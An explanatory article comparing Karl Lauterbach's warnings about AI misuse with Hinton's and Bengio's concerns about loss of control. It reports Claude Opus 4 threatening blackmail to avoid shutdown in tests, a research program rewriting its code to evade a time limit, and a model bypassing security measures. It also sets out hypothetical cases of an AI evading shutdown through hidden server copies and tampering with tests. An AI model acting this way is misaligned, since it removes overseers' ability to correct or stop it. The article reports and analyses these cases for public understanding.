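# Karl Lauterbach's warnings about existential risk and loss of control over AI

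## Lauterbach's role in the German debate on AI

Karl Lauterbach is a German physician, epidemiologist and Social Democratic (SPD) politician. He was federal health minister from December 2021 to May 2025 and now chairs the research and technology committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. In September 2026, while German newspapers and broadcasters were discussing whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, the Cologne daily *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* published Jochen Gaugele's interview *Lauterbach*, with a headline about substances that terrorists could use. Warnings about AI on this scale come mostly from computer scientists and people at AI companies. Lauterbach's background is in public health, and his committee post has a limited connection to AI.

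Lauterbach studied medicine in Germany, then epidemiology and health policy at Harvard. He later headed an institute for health economics and clinical epidemiology at the University of Cologne, and he entered the Bundestag in 2005. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Prof. Dr. Karl Lauterbach* (2025), his official parliamentary page, lists him as the SPD member for a constituency in North Rhine-Westphalia. Most Germans know him from the Covid-19 pandemic, when he argued for strict precautions, first as a member of parliament and then as minister. None of this trained him in computer science, so he has to rely on other people's research about how AI systems work and fail, as nearly all legislators do.

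### What a committee chair can do

The committee's full name is the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, carried out to advise a parliament. The chair calls, prepares and runs the committee's meetings. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (2026), an agenda that Lauterbach signed for 28 January 2026, gives an example of the committee's ordinary business. It opened with a public session on career structures at universities, with five invited experts, two proposed by the Christian Democrats and one each by the SPD, the Greens and the Left. In a closed session, the members were then to go through motions and government reports, including one on funding AI and data infrastructure for research.

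As a committee chair, Lauterbach can bring a subject to the attention of members and, in public sessions, journalists. He cannot make law, since a committee only makes recommendations and the full Bundestag votes, and he cannot give instructions to a ministry. His role is further limited because much of the political business of AI goes through the Bundestag's separate committee for digital affairs and the government's digital ministry, under the Christian Democrat Karsten Wildberger.

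Lauterbach's committee has its own source of scientific advice, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). In July 2026 he and five other members signed the foreword to a long TAB study on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The study found the evidence unsettled. Language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) match or beat human experts on many written tests of biological knowledge. But a first larger trial in real laboratories suggested that, for at least some basic tasks in molecular biology, they help people with little laboratory experience no more than ordinary internet tools do. TAB's English summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, adds that nobody can reliably assess how this will change and calls for continuous monitoring.

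The previous parliament's research committee commissioned the study, at the defence committee's suggestion, before Lauterbach became chair, so it was not his own initiative. The foreword, which he signed, describes the fears in the international debate without endorsing any of them, so it is weak evidence of his own views.

### His support for medical and European AI

As health minister, Lauterbach promoted AI. He said at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg that Germany could become a world centre of AI-based cancer research, according to *Lauterbach*, an undated item from the medical news service Journalmed. His reason was that Germany's health insurers hold a large and uniform body of data on their members, which he said other European countries and the United States lack in this form. He saw great international potential in combining this data with the electronic patient record,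 a digital file of a person's diagnoses and treatments.

A program that learns to recognise tumours, or to predict which patients will respond to a drug, needs many cases with comparable entries. Germany has an advantage because most people there belong to statutory insurers that bill by common rules. This may not be enough to make it a world centre, since such research also takes computing power, money and companies willing to turn results into products.

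Lauterbach has since spoken about those gaps. At a conference in Berlin in early November 2026, he said that German basic research was among the best in the world but reached patients too slowly, according to the Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lauterbach* (2026). He mainly blamed a shortage of investors willing to finance young companies. He also complained that the European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs, was often much slower than its American counterpart, though good. He said his committee was working on recommendations for moving research into medical care faster. These remarks were about medical research as a whole, and they show that he wants new technology to arrive sooner.

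Two weeks later he discussed the AI industry in an interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Unternehmen-Heute's *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor*, a news agency report of 21 November 2026, summarises it. Lauterbach had visited AI companies and laboratories in the United States and China in the preceding months, and he said that people there regard Germany as an onlooker and a customer. He wants Germany and Europe to develop ambitious AI models of their own and to spend far more on them than the government plans. He called Wildberger's programme for new data centres a step in the right direction but too small. He also warned German manufacturers against relying on the leading American providers. He argued that manufacturers help to train these models by using them, and so lose their industrial know-how and make Germany easier to blackmail.

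The dangers in that report are economic, but Lauterbach has also warned about terrorism. Someone who thinks advanced AI could do terrible harm has a reason to want fewer organisations racing to build it, yet Lauterbach wants at least one more, in Europe. He could answer that Europe will have no say over the safety of systems it merely buys. But that answer only works if a European developer would be more careful than the American and Chinese ones, and a developer that starts far behind is under pressure to hurry.

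### Misuse, loss of control and existential risk

German reporting on AI often runs several different dangers together. An invented example helps to separate them.

Suppose a pharmaceutical company runs an AI system that designs molecules and orders the ingredients from suppliers. An employee with a grudge asks it for a poison, and it produces one. This is *misuse*, meaning harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. The system followed the employee's instructions, and the company can still switch it off.

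Suppose nobody at the company means any harm. The engineers have trained the system to find as many promising drugs as possible, and every interruption lowers its score. One evening they tell it to stop, but it goes on placing orders from a copy of itself on a rented server, through accounts the engineers don't know about. This is *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can happen if training has produced a system that treats the stop command as another obstacle, even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate humans.

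The two dangers need different remedies. The company could have guarded against the employee by restricting access and blocking certain requests, and the suppliers could have checked the order. Those measures do much less in the second case, where the engineers needed to know, before connecting the system to anything, that it would accept correction. The two dangers can also combine, for instance if someone steals a powerful system and runs it with no way to stop it.

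Neither case is an *existential risk*, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A poisoning that kills three hundred people is a catastrophe, but humanity recovers from it. A runaway ordering program that a hosting company disconnects the next morning costs some money. An existential risk would require something more, such as a pathogen that spreads around the world or a system that people cannot outwit.

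The second of these involves *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The engineers in the example still have good options, since they can trace the payments and call the server's owner. A superintelligence could foresee those moves and prepare for them. People who fear extinction through loss of control usually have in mind a superintelligence or a system that is becoming one. Fear of misuse doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a much weaker system could help a terrorist.

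### The government's answer of July 2025

The opposition had raised the loss of control over AI in the Bundestag more than a year before Lauterbach's interview. In summer 2025 the parliamentary group of the far-right AfD put thirty written questions to the government about AI systems that act on their own. The group cited two cases. In one, Claude Opus 4, a model made by the American company Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The group said this happened in 84 percent of the test runs, but Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. In the other case, a research program by the Japanese company Sakana AI altered its own code to get around a time limit.

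The digital ministry issued the federal government's reply, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The government had no further information on the Claude tests. It referred to sources including the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its general picture of what AI can do.

It then answered four questions together, including how it would keep models already in use from becoming uncontrollable and whether it was considering a moratorium on AI that can modify itself. It replied that the European Union's AI Act regulates AI models and that Germany plans no national rules alongside it. From August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The law presumes such a risk once a model's training has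 used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and monitors for unforeseen risks.

The government offered no opinion on the moratorium itself. Elsewhere in the reply it explained that general-purpose models need no official approval before release, but that providers have to notify the authorities of a model with systemic risk, and a code of practice provides for outside evaluations. This position is coherent, since a model trained in California reaches every member state at once and a purely German rule would achieve little. It also means that a member of the Bundestag who worries about loss of control can do little about it in Berlin, even if their party, like Lauterbach's, belongs to the governing coalition.

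Research funding is one policy tool that remains, and it falls within Lauterbach's committee's field. The German government put its spending on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethical AI at about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024. Five university AI centres, which do some of this work along with much else, received another 50 million a year.

### September 2026

By late summer 2026, the subject had moved from parliamentary documents to the evening news. On 25 August, the German Science Media Center, which arranges expert briefings for journalists, held one on language models, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). The moderator opened by saying that developers seemed partly surprised by what their own models could do, for example when a model bypassed security measures to solve a test task and gained internet access unnoticed.

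A researcher at Anthropic then resigned. On 14 September, Euronews' *KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst* (2026) mentioned the resignation alongside reports of models hacking into outside systems. It also described technology companies pressing for safeguards before AI slipped out of control.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026), published by the German public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk on 14 September, reported that more and more developers were warning of an AI that could wipe out humanity. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of the American AI company OpenAI, were asking for a breathing space after several incidents in which AI software acted on its own.

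Reactions in Germany varied. Alena Buyx, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, said that scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years and that the worldwide AI race worried her, according to *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). Deutschlandfunk also mentioned experts who think the extinction scenarios are exaggerated, and the Schwarzwälder Bote's *Weltuntergang durch KI* asked whether talk of doomsday distracts from the real dangers. In the Bundestag, members of several parliamentary groups called for more safety and greater independence in AI, the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 25 September in *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

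The objection about distraction is weaker when applied to misuse, which was also in the news that month. On 11 September, *KI-Firma* (2026) in the Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that an AI company had blocked activity that may have been research into biological weapons. Lauterbach, a doctor who had spent the pandemic explaining infection risks to the public, was an obvious person to ask about the danger.

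## What Lauterbach has said about the dangers of AI

Lauterbach's most reliably attributed warning about AI, from a September 2026 interview, concerns terrorism. Two months earlier, he had been involved in a parliamentary hearing on AI and biological weapons. In November, he spoke about the danger of Germany's dependence on foreign AI companies.

### The hearing of July 2026

TAB's study on AI and biological weapons was the subject of a public hearing on 8 July 2026, according to TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026). Lauterbach signed the study's foreword the same day. TAB's published programme allotted him five minutes for opening remarks in the 90-minute session.

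The hearing covered whether AI and biotechnology together could make biological weapons easier to produce and use, or lead to new kinds of them. It also covered how governments could reduce the risk without holding back useful research too much. The five experts who gave short talks included Roman Wölfel, who heads the German armed forces' institute of microbiology, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, who spoke about the knowledge that AI models can provide.

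The foreword shows that Lauterbach knew of a cautious and detailed study of the subject before he talked to the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, though it isn't a warning of his own.

### The interview of September 2026

Gaugele's interview was online by 16 September. Its headline quotes Lauterbach: "KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln" ("AI can very soon develop substances usable for terrorism"). A second Cologne newspaper, the *Kölnische Rundschau*, ran it under the same headline.

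On 16 September the broadcaster n-tv published *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (Stoppel, 2026), a thought experiment about a superintelligence that exterminates humanity. According to the article, the resignation at Anthropic had fuelled the debate, and some insiders thought extinction was a real risk within a few years. Lauterbach may have been responding to the same debate, but his headline is about the danger of misuse, specifically by terrorists who use something an AI system has produced. The headline presents this claim as his own view, without attributing it to a scientist or a company.

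The claim could mean two things. The first is that AI will "very soon" be able to design a harmful substance on a computer. AI could already do this by 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a program for finding medicines could also propose toxic molecules. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of them.

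He might also mean that AI will soon help terrorists obtain and use such a substance. This claim is more worrying and much harder to test. Most of the relevant research is about biological weapons, but "substances" would normally include chemical poisons too, so the research covers only part of what he said.

### Can AI help people make biological weapons?

Language models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but a terrorist would need more than correct answers. Researchers have therefore compared how people perform with and without help from AI. According to the study published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the results are inconsistent and outsiders can hardly check them. The organisations that run these experiments often withhold the tasks, the data or the qualifications of the graders, usually for security reasons.

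Several of the larger experiments found no statistically significant benefit from AI, for beginners or experts. But in a more recent one, students with little or no background in biology gave markedly better answers when they used several language models together, in some cases matching or surpassing experts. The questions came from written tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the students could have done the work in a laboratory.

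In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory with access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the group without it, but the difference was not significant.

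This result counts against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could turn a layperson into a capable biologist. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, which the trial could easily have missed because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although their data were also compatible with no benefit.

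The trial provides even less evidence about Lauterbach's "very soon", because it tested models that were already more than a year old when he gave the interview. Newer models are far more capable and may be better at working out why an experiment failed.

The choice of participants also matters. A novice may not know what to ask, or may follow bad advice without noticing. Someone with a biology degree can spot the mistake and ask again, but needs less help to begin with, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than for a novice. The Bundestag study leaves this question open, along with how much specialised biological AI models would add to what chatbots can do.

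The question about trained people appears to be a practical one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University and an expert on biological threats, was so shocked by a chatbot's suggestions that he had to go outside for some air, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen*. This is only one person's reaction, but Relman is better placed than most people to judge whether such suggestions are dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that scientists had sought its AI's help with questionable research, according to the *Rhein-Zeitung*. They may have had legitimate aims, since research on dangerous organisms can also serve medicine or defence, but a developer can't assume that only laypeople will ask.

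Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. The lower threshold covers known kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that capability tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

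The lower threshold is more relevant to Lauterbach's claim, because terrorists don't need a novel weapon. In the same month as his interview, then, Anthropic was already taking precautions against roughly the danger he described. But precautions are weaker evidence than a demonstration, because a company may tighten its safeguards when it can't rule out that a model would help. Anthropic is also judging its own products.

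Even with good advice, an attacker would still have much to do. In the Bundestag paper, Harald König, who led the TAB study, stresses the practical obstacles. Making a weapon takes laboratory skills, and producing a dangerous agent is only part of the work. Better scores in planning exercises would not show that people could overcome these obstacles. König adds that a small attack may not require all the steps of a state weapons programme. The obstacles are therefore a better reason to doubt a catastrophe with millions of deaths than to dismiss terrorism altogether.

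Chatbot safeguards are another obstacle, but people can lie about why they want information. The title of *Biowaffen durch KI-Einsatz* (2026), an assessment of the danger by a security researcher at Osnabrück University, refers to such lies with a German idiom for telling tall tales. A chatbot can refuse an openly malicious request fairly easily, but it has more trouble with a plausible story about vaccine research, because real vaccine researchers ask similar questions.

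Lauterbach's warning is plausible on this evidence, particularly as it applies to people who already have some training. His "very soon" is harder to defend. Nobody has publicly shown that current models enable terrorists to produce a usable weapon, and nobody can check his forecast unless he gives a timeframe.

### Extinction and loss of control

A terrorist attack with a poison would not be an existential risk, and nothing in the headline suggests that Lauterbach was predicting human extinction. An article in the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* about a week after the interview hints that he may have discussed extinction elsewhere. It covered five ways AI could wipe out humanity, ranging from paper clips to biological weapons. The paper clips refer to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible uses up everything people need to live.

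Schmitz writes in the introduction to *Von Büroklammern bis Biowaffen* that the researcher behind the scenarios agrees with a Cologne politician. This could be Lauterbach, since his constituency includes part of Cologne and the same newspaper had just interviewed him about AI. But Schmitz doesn't name the politician, so the remark doesn't show that Lauterbach has warned about extinction or fears a loss of control.

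### What he has asked for

In November Lauterbach turned to economic dangers. Unternehmen-Heute reported that he told *Der Spiegel* he was dismayed that Germany was, for the first time, not playing a substantial part in shaping a new technology. This somewhat overstates Germany's earlier role, since American companies dominated personal computers and the consumer internet. He also compared German industry's use of American AI to a needle that draws off the economy's lifeblood.

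These remarks are about dependence, not misuse or loss of control. Lauterbach thinks Europe can still build ambitious models of its own, but said the government's current plans would make Germany a minor player at best.

The higher spending he wants would do little by itself to stop the terrorists he mentioned in his September interview, because they could use whichever model had the weakest safeguards, wherever it came from. A European developer might add to the problem by publishing its model for anyone to download, since users can remove the safeguards from a model that runs on their own computers. The best safety argument for his plan is that Europe would gain engineers who understand the most capable systems and can test them for dangerous abilities.

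Other measures target misuse more directly. The Bundestag study discusses export controls, protection for specialised biological models and their data, and checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. For example, companies that make genetic material to order can screen customers' orders. This screening works whichever chatbot the customer used, although the study warns that AI-designed sequences might get past it.

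No single measure is reliable, which is a reason to combine several. In November 2026, researchers called for safeguards at multiple levels in medicine and biology, according to *KI in der Medizin und Biologie* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw. They also pointed to the benefits of AI for new drugs and therapies, which Lauterbach wants to see sooner. His committee could recommend such safeguards alongside more money for European AI. The government could then make public funding conditional on developers testing their models for dangerous biological abilities before release.

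## How his warnings compare with those of Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists to warn that humanity could lose control of AI. Both did early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Like Lauterbach, they worry about terrorists using AI, but their best-known warnings are about loss of control, which he has discussed much less.

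Lauterbach comes closest to warning about loss of control in Deutschlandfunk's news report *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (16 September 2026). According to the caption under his photograph, he warns of risks from uncontrolled AI. The German word *unkontrolliert* can describe AI that has escaped human control, but also AI that no authority supervises. The report is about politicians, probably including Lauterbach, who want international regulation, so the caption may refer only to a lack of supervision.

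### How people could lose control of an AI system

The argument begins with how companies train AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, so developers don't write its aims directly, and the score only roughly captures what they want. Suppose a company rewards a programming model whenever its code passes automatic tests. The model may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, which scores just as well. Developers can't tell which it has learned just by looking at the numbers inside the model. This is one reason alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend, is difficult.

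A system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its aim, meaning only an outcome that its actions reliably promote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone switches it off. Money, computing power and access to other computers are also useful for almost any aim. So a system might resist shutdown and gather resources even if nobody trained it to value survival or power.

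People can easily stop a weak system that behaves like this. A more capable one might behave well while its developers are watching, copy itself to other computers or persuade people to help it. Hinton stressed persuasion at a conference in May 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He said that AI systems will have learned from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people, and that even if they can't pull levers themselves, they can get people to do it.

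The argument could fail at any of these points. Developers may give a system aims that are close enough to the ones they intended. A system may handle one short task at a time and have no long-term plan that a shutdown would disrupt. Even a system with bad aims may remain controllable if it has few permissions and other software monitors it. But customers want AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and an agent is more useful when it has access to email, code and money. The argument is therefore a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely it is.

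In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, which the AfD group cited in the Bundestag, the model resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. This suggests that a model can resist shutdown, at least in a scenario that leaves it few other options. It is much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop such a system, because the employee the model threatened was fictional.

### Hinton's position

Hinton was a vice president at Google until May 2023. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said he was leaving partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare. He had come to believe that digital intelligence has a large advantage. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, mostly through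 language.

Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In his banquet speech in Stockholm, he warned that people might soon use AI to create terrible new viruses, which is close to Lauterbach's warning about terrorists. He also warned of a longer-term existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than humans. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said, a line that *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen, 2026) quotes. He added that companies pursuing short-term profits would not put safety first, and he called for urgent research on how to prevent such beings from wanting to take control.

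The same month, Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years, and he repeated the range in 2025. He did not calculate it from data, and it is best read as his judgment that extinction is neither certain nor remote. This fits his remark that nobody knows whether people can stay in control.

Hinton has been less sure about the remedy, and in 2023 he said he wasn't certain there was one. By 2025 he was arguing that AI companies should devote far more of their computing power, perhaps a third, to safety research.

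Hinton shares Lauterbach's enthusiasm for medical AI. According to heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told a trade fair in Berlin that AI would be great for healthcare. This enthusiasm is compatible with their warnings, since a program that reads scans doesn't need to be an agent that outwits people. But the companies most likely to build a superintelligence also sell many of the models that doctors and researchers use.

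### Bengio's position

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, told the Associated Press in 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. Since then he has put much of his effort into building an alternative to the AI agents that companies are developing.

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit. Fersen reports that he did so because leading AI systems already showed signs of self-preservation and deceptive behaviour. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing aims of its own. Such a system would have no reason to resist shutdown. It could also judge the plans of an AI agent and block the dangerous ones.

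Bengio's Scientist AI proposal addresses the right step in the loss-of-control argument, but it has two weaknesses. Companies may prefer agents because agents can do more work without help. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Its second edition, published in February 2026, is more cautious than his own statements. It found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

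Bengio's personal estimates are more alarming. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 percent. In October 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that major dangers could arrive within five to ten years or sooner. His case therefore depends less on an exact number, but it still requires comparing risks, because slowing AI down could also delay treatments that save lives.

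Bengio went further in October 2026 with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded employees to leave the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It is hard to know whether this would make AI safer. Employees who stay may help their companies build stronger models faster, but if they leave, the companies lose the people most likely to object from inside.

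Bengio's advice is also hard to reconcile with Lauterbach's plan for Europe to build its own ambitious models. A European developer would need experienced engineers, and many of them work at the companies Bengio wants people to leave. The two men could still agree on a European project that put safety research ahead of catching up with the Americans, but Lauterbach has mainly described his plan in terms of competition and dependence.

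### The joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement doesn't call for a ban, a pause or any particular law, which made it easier for people who disagree about policy to sign.

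That March, the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had published a more specific letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not.

In October 2025, both men signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would not cover today's chatbots or medical AI. The statement doesn't specify how governments would recognise a project heading towards superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. According to Fersen, the signatories included Russell and two prominent figures of the American right, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

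There is no evidence that Lauterbach signed any of these statements. Fersen doesn't name him among the prominent signatories, but he could still have signed, since the statements have far more signatories than an article could list.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has sought support from German politicians. In April 2026 its *Campaign Statement* for Germany named one supporter, Lauterbach's fellow Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves, but not Lauterbach himself. The group seems to have adapted the page from campaigns elsewhere, because the text says that Canada should negotiate the ban.

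### Where the three agree and differ

For Lauterbach, the table relies on the headline of his September interview, the Deutschlandfunk caption and his remarks on European AI in November.

| | Lauterbach | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Terrorists using AI; "uncontrolled AI", which could mean several things | Misuse, and loss of control over AI more intelligent than people | Misuse, and loss of control over AI agents |
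| Severity | Not stated | Up to human extinction | Up to human extinction |
| Timing | "Very soon" for substances that terrorists could use | Extinction possible within thirty years | Major dangers possible within five to ten years, or sooner |
| Probability | Not stated | 10 to 20 percent for extinction | About 20 percent for catastrophe (2023); says even 1 percent for extinction is too high |
| Grounds | Not stated | The advantages of digital over human intelligence; companies' pursuit of profit | Signs of deception and self-preservation in current systems |
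| Remedy | Not stated for terrorism; more European AI to reduce dependence | Much more safety research; no superintelligence until it is safe | AI without aims of its own; no superintelligence until it is safe |

Lauterbach clearly agrees with Hinton and Bengio about misuse. But his "very soon" can't be compared with Hinton's thirty years, because Lauterbach was talking about a dangerous substance and Hinton about the end of humanity. Someone could accept Lauterbach's warning about the substance and reject the argument about loss of control, or the reverse.

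### What a politician's warning can add

Lauterbach can put the subject on the political agenda. The Bundestag's *Sicherheit von KI im Zeitalter von KI-Agenten* (2026), a page dated 9 October, covers an expert session on AI safety in the age of AI agents that his committee has held or planned. Agents are central to the loss-of-control argument, so the session is closer to Hinton's and Bengio's concerns than anything Lauterbach himself is known to have said.

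Politicians can also bring a warning to people who don't follow AI research. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in the European Parliament. Legislators can propose laws too. According to Fersen, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists. Lauterbach has proposed nothing comparable, and EU law leaves Germany little room to act alone.

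He would also have to persuade his coalition partners. The government said in mid-September that it took the warnings very seriously, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026). But in the same report, Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister at the digital ministry, complained that Europe concentrates too much on regulation. He said the EU's AI Act was very complicated and had not brought developers to Europe.

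A politician who only repeats researchers' warnings adds no evidence to them. Lauterbach does not name Hinton or Bengio as a source in any of the statements in the table, so it is unclear whether he relies on them. His training is most useful on biological dangers, where he can judge how a pathogen might spread and what a health system could do about it, but it gives him no special insight into whether a future AI system would accept a shutdown command.

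Hinton and Bengio's authority has limits too. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, considers the fear of extinction badly mistaken, so a politician who quotes only those two would mislead the public about expert opinion. In Heil's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, the German novelist Karl von Wendt points to Hinton, Bengio and Russell to show that serious experts share his fears. Citing them is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the fears as science fiction, but it can't replace examining the argument itself.

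### Objections and replies

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what researchers assume when they write about existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found that many of these papers compare machines with humans in misleading ways, and a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. Some researchers treat machine consciousness as a matter of time, although philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is possible.

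This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the argument about training and shutdown doesn't depend on AI being conscious, because a system that reliably works around attempts to stop it would be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

Bareis and colleagues' criticism of probabilities is harder to answer. They argue that such figures make speculation look objective. For example, one paper in the review suggests that AI systems built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The same criticism applies to Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. A defender could reply that politicians have to weigh dangers somehow, and that a rough number is easier to challenge than a word like "serious". But the number then needs to come with its reasons, which news reports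 often leave out.

The review also found that almost none of the papers consider what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and the power of the companies that own them. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make explosive growth in machine intelligence unlikely. Such limits could delay or prevent superintelligence, but they are less reassuring about loss of control in general, because a system doesn't have to be vastly more intelligent than people to cause serious trouble. AI has also become far more capable since the researchers searched for papers. Hinton does discuss the companies, whose pursuit of profit is one of his main reasons for concern.

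Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every scientific view. Their search also predates tests like Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4. Their conclusion that policymakers shouldn't prioritize these scenarios is therefore stronger than a review of 81 papers can support. But they identify questions politicians should ask about any warning, including who is making it and what they stand to gain.

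Ackerl and Heil, whose review gives this advice, work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The institute also runs TAB, the scientific advisory office for Lauterbach's committee, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Forschung, Technologie, Raumfahrt und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025). Their review is not an official TAB assessment.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the debate focuses on the wrong dangers. Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics, told Bergt (2026), in *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*, that AI is a danger, but in a different way than people usually present it. Bareis and colleagues want more attention for present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Politicians' time is limited, so talking about extinction takes attention away from these problems. Some measures would help with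 both kinds of danger, though. For example, outside testing of models could reveal discrimination as well as attempts to evade supervision.

A more cynical objection is that warnings about superintelligence are advertising. If a company's product could end the world, it must be very powerful, and investors may want a share in the company. Fersen traces this charge in Germany to a 2023 netzpolitik.org commentary, which called AI hype the best marketing technology companies could wish for.

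Fersen answers that companies advertise superintelligence but fight the warnings about it. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The same year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set up a 100-million-dollar campaign network for politicians friendly to AI. Fersen argues that the industry would encourage warnings if they raised share prices. He adds that it is hard to accuse Hinton and Bengio of having something to sell.

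His answer works well for those two scientists but less well for the industry as a whole. Altman, who runs the company where Brockman is president, has called for a slowdown, so a company's leaders can warn about AI and oppose strict rules at the same time. Fersen also argues that Germans who dismiss the warnings as marketing are unintentionally repeating the arguments of American investors who want fewer rules. That may be true, but the warnings could still be marketing.

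Lauterbach doesn't sell AI either, but he wants the government to spend far more on it, and the public may be more willing to pay for that if it believes AI is powerful. That is a reason to ask him for evidence, as one would ask a company, but it doesn't affect whether terrorists could soon use AI to make a poison.
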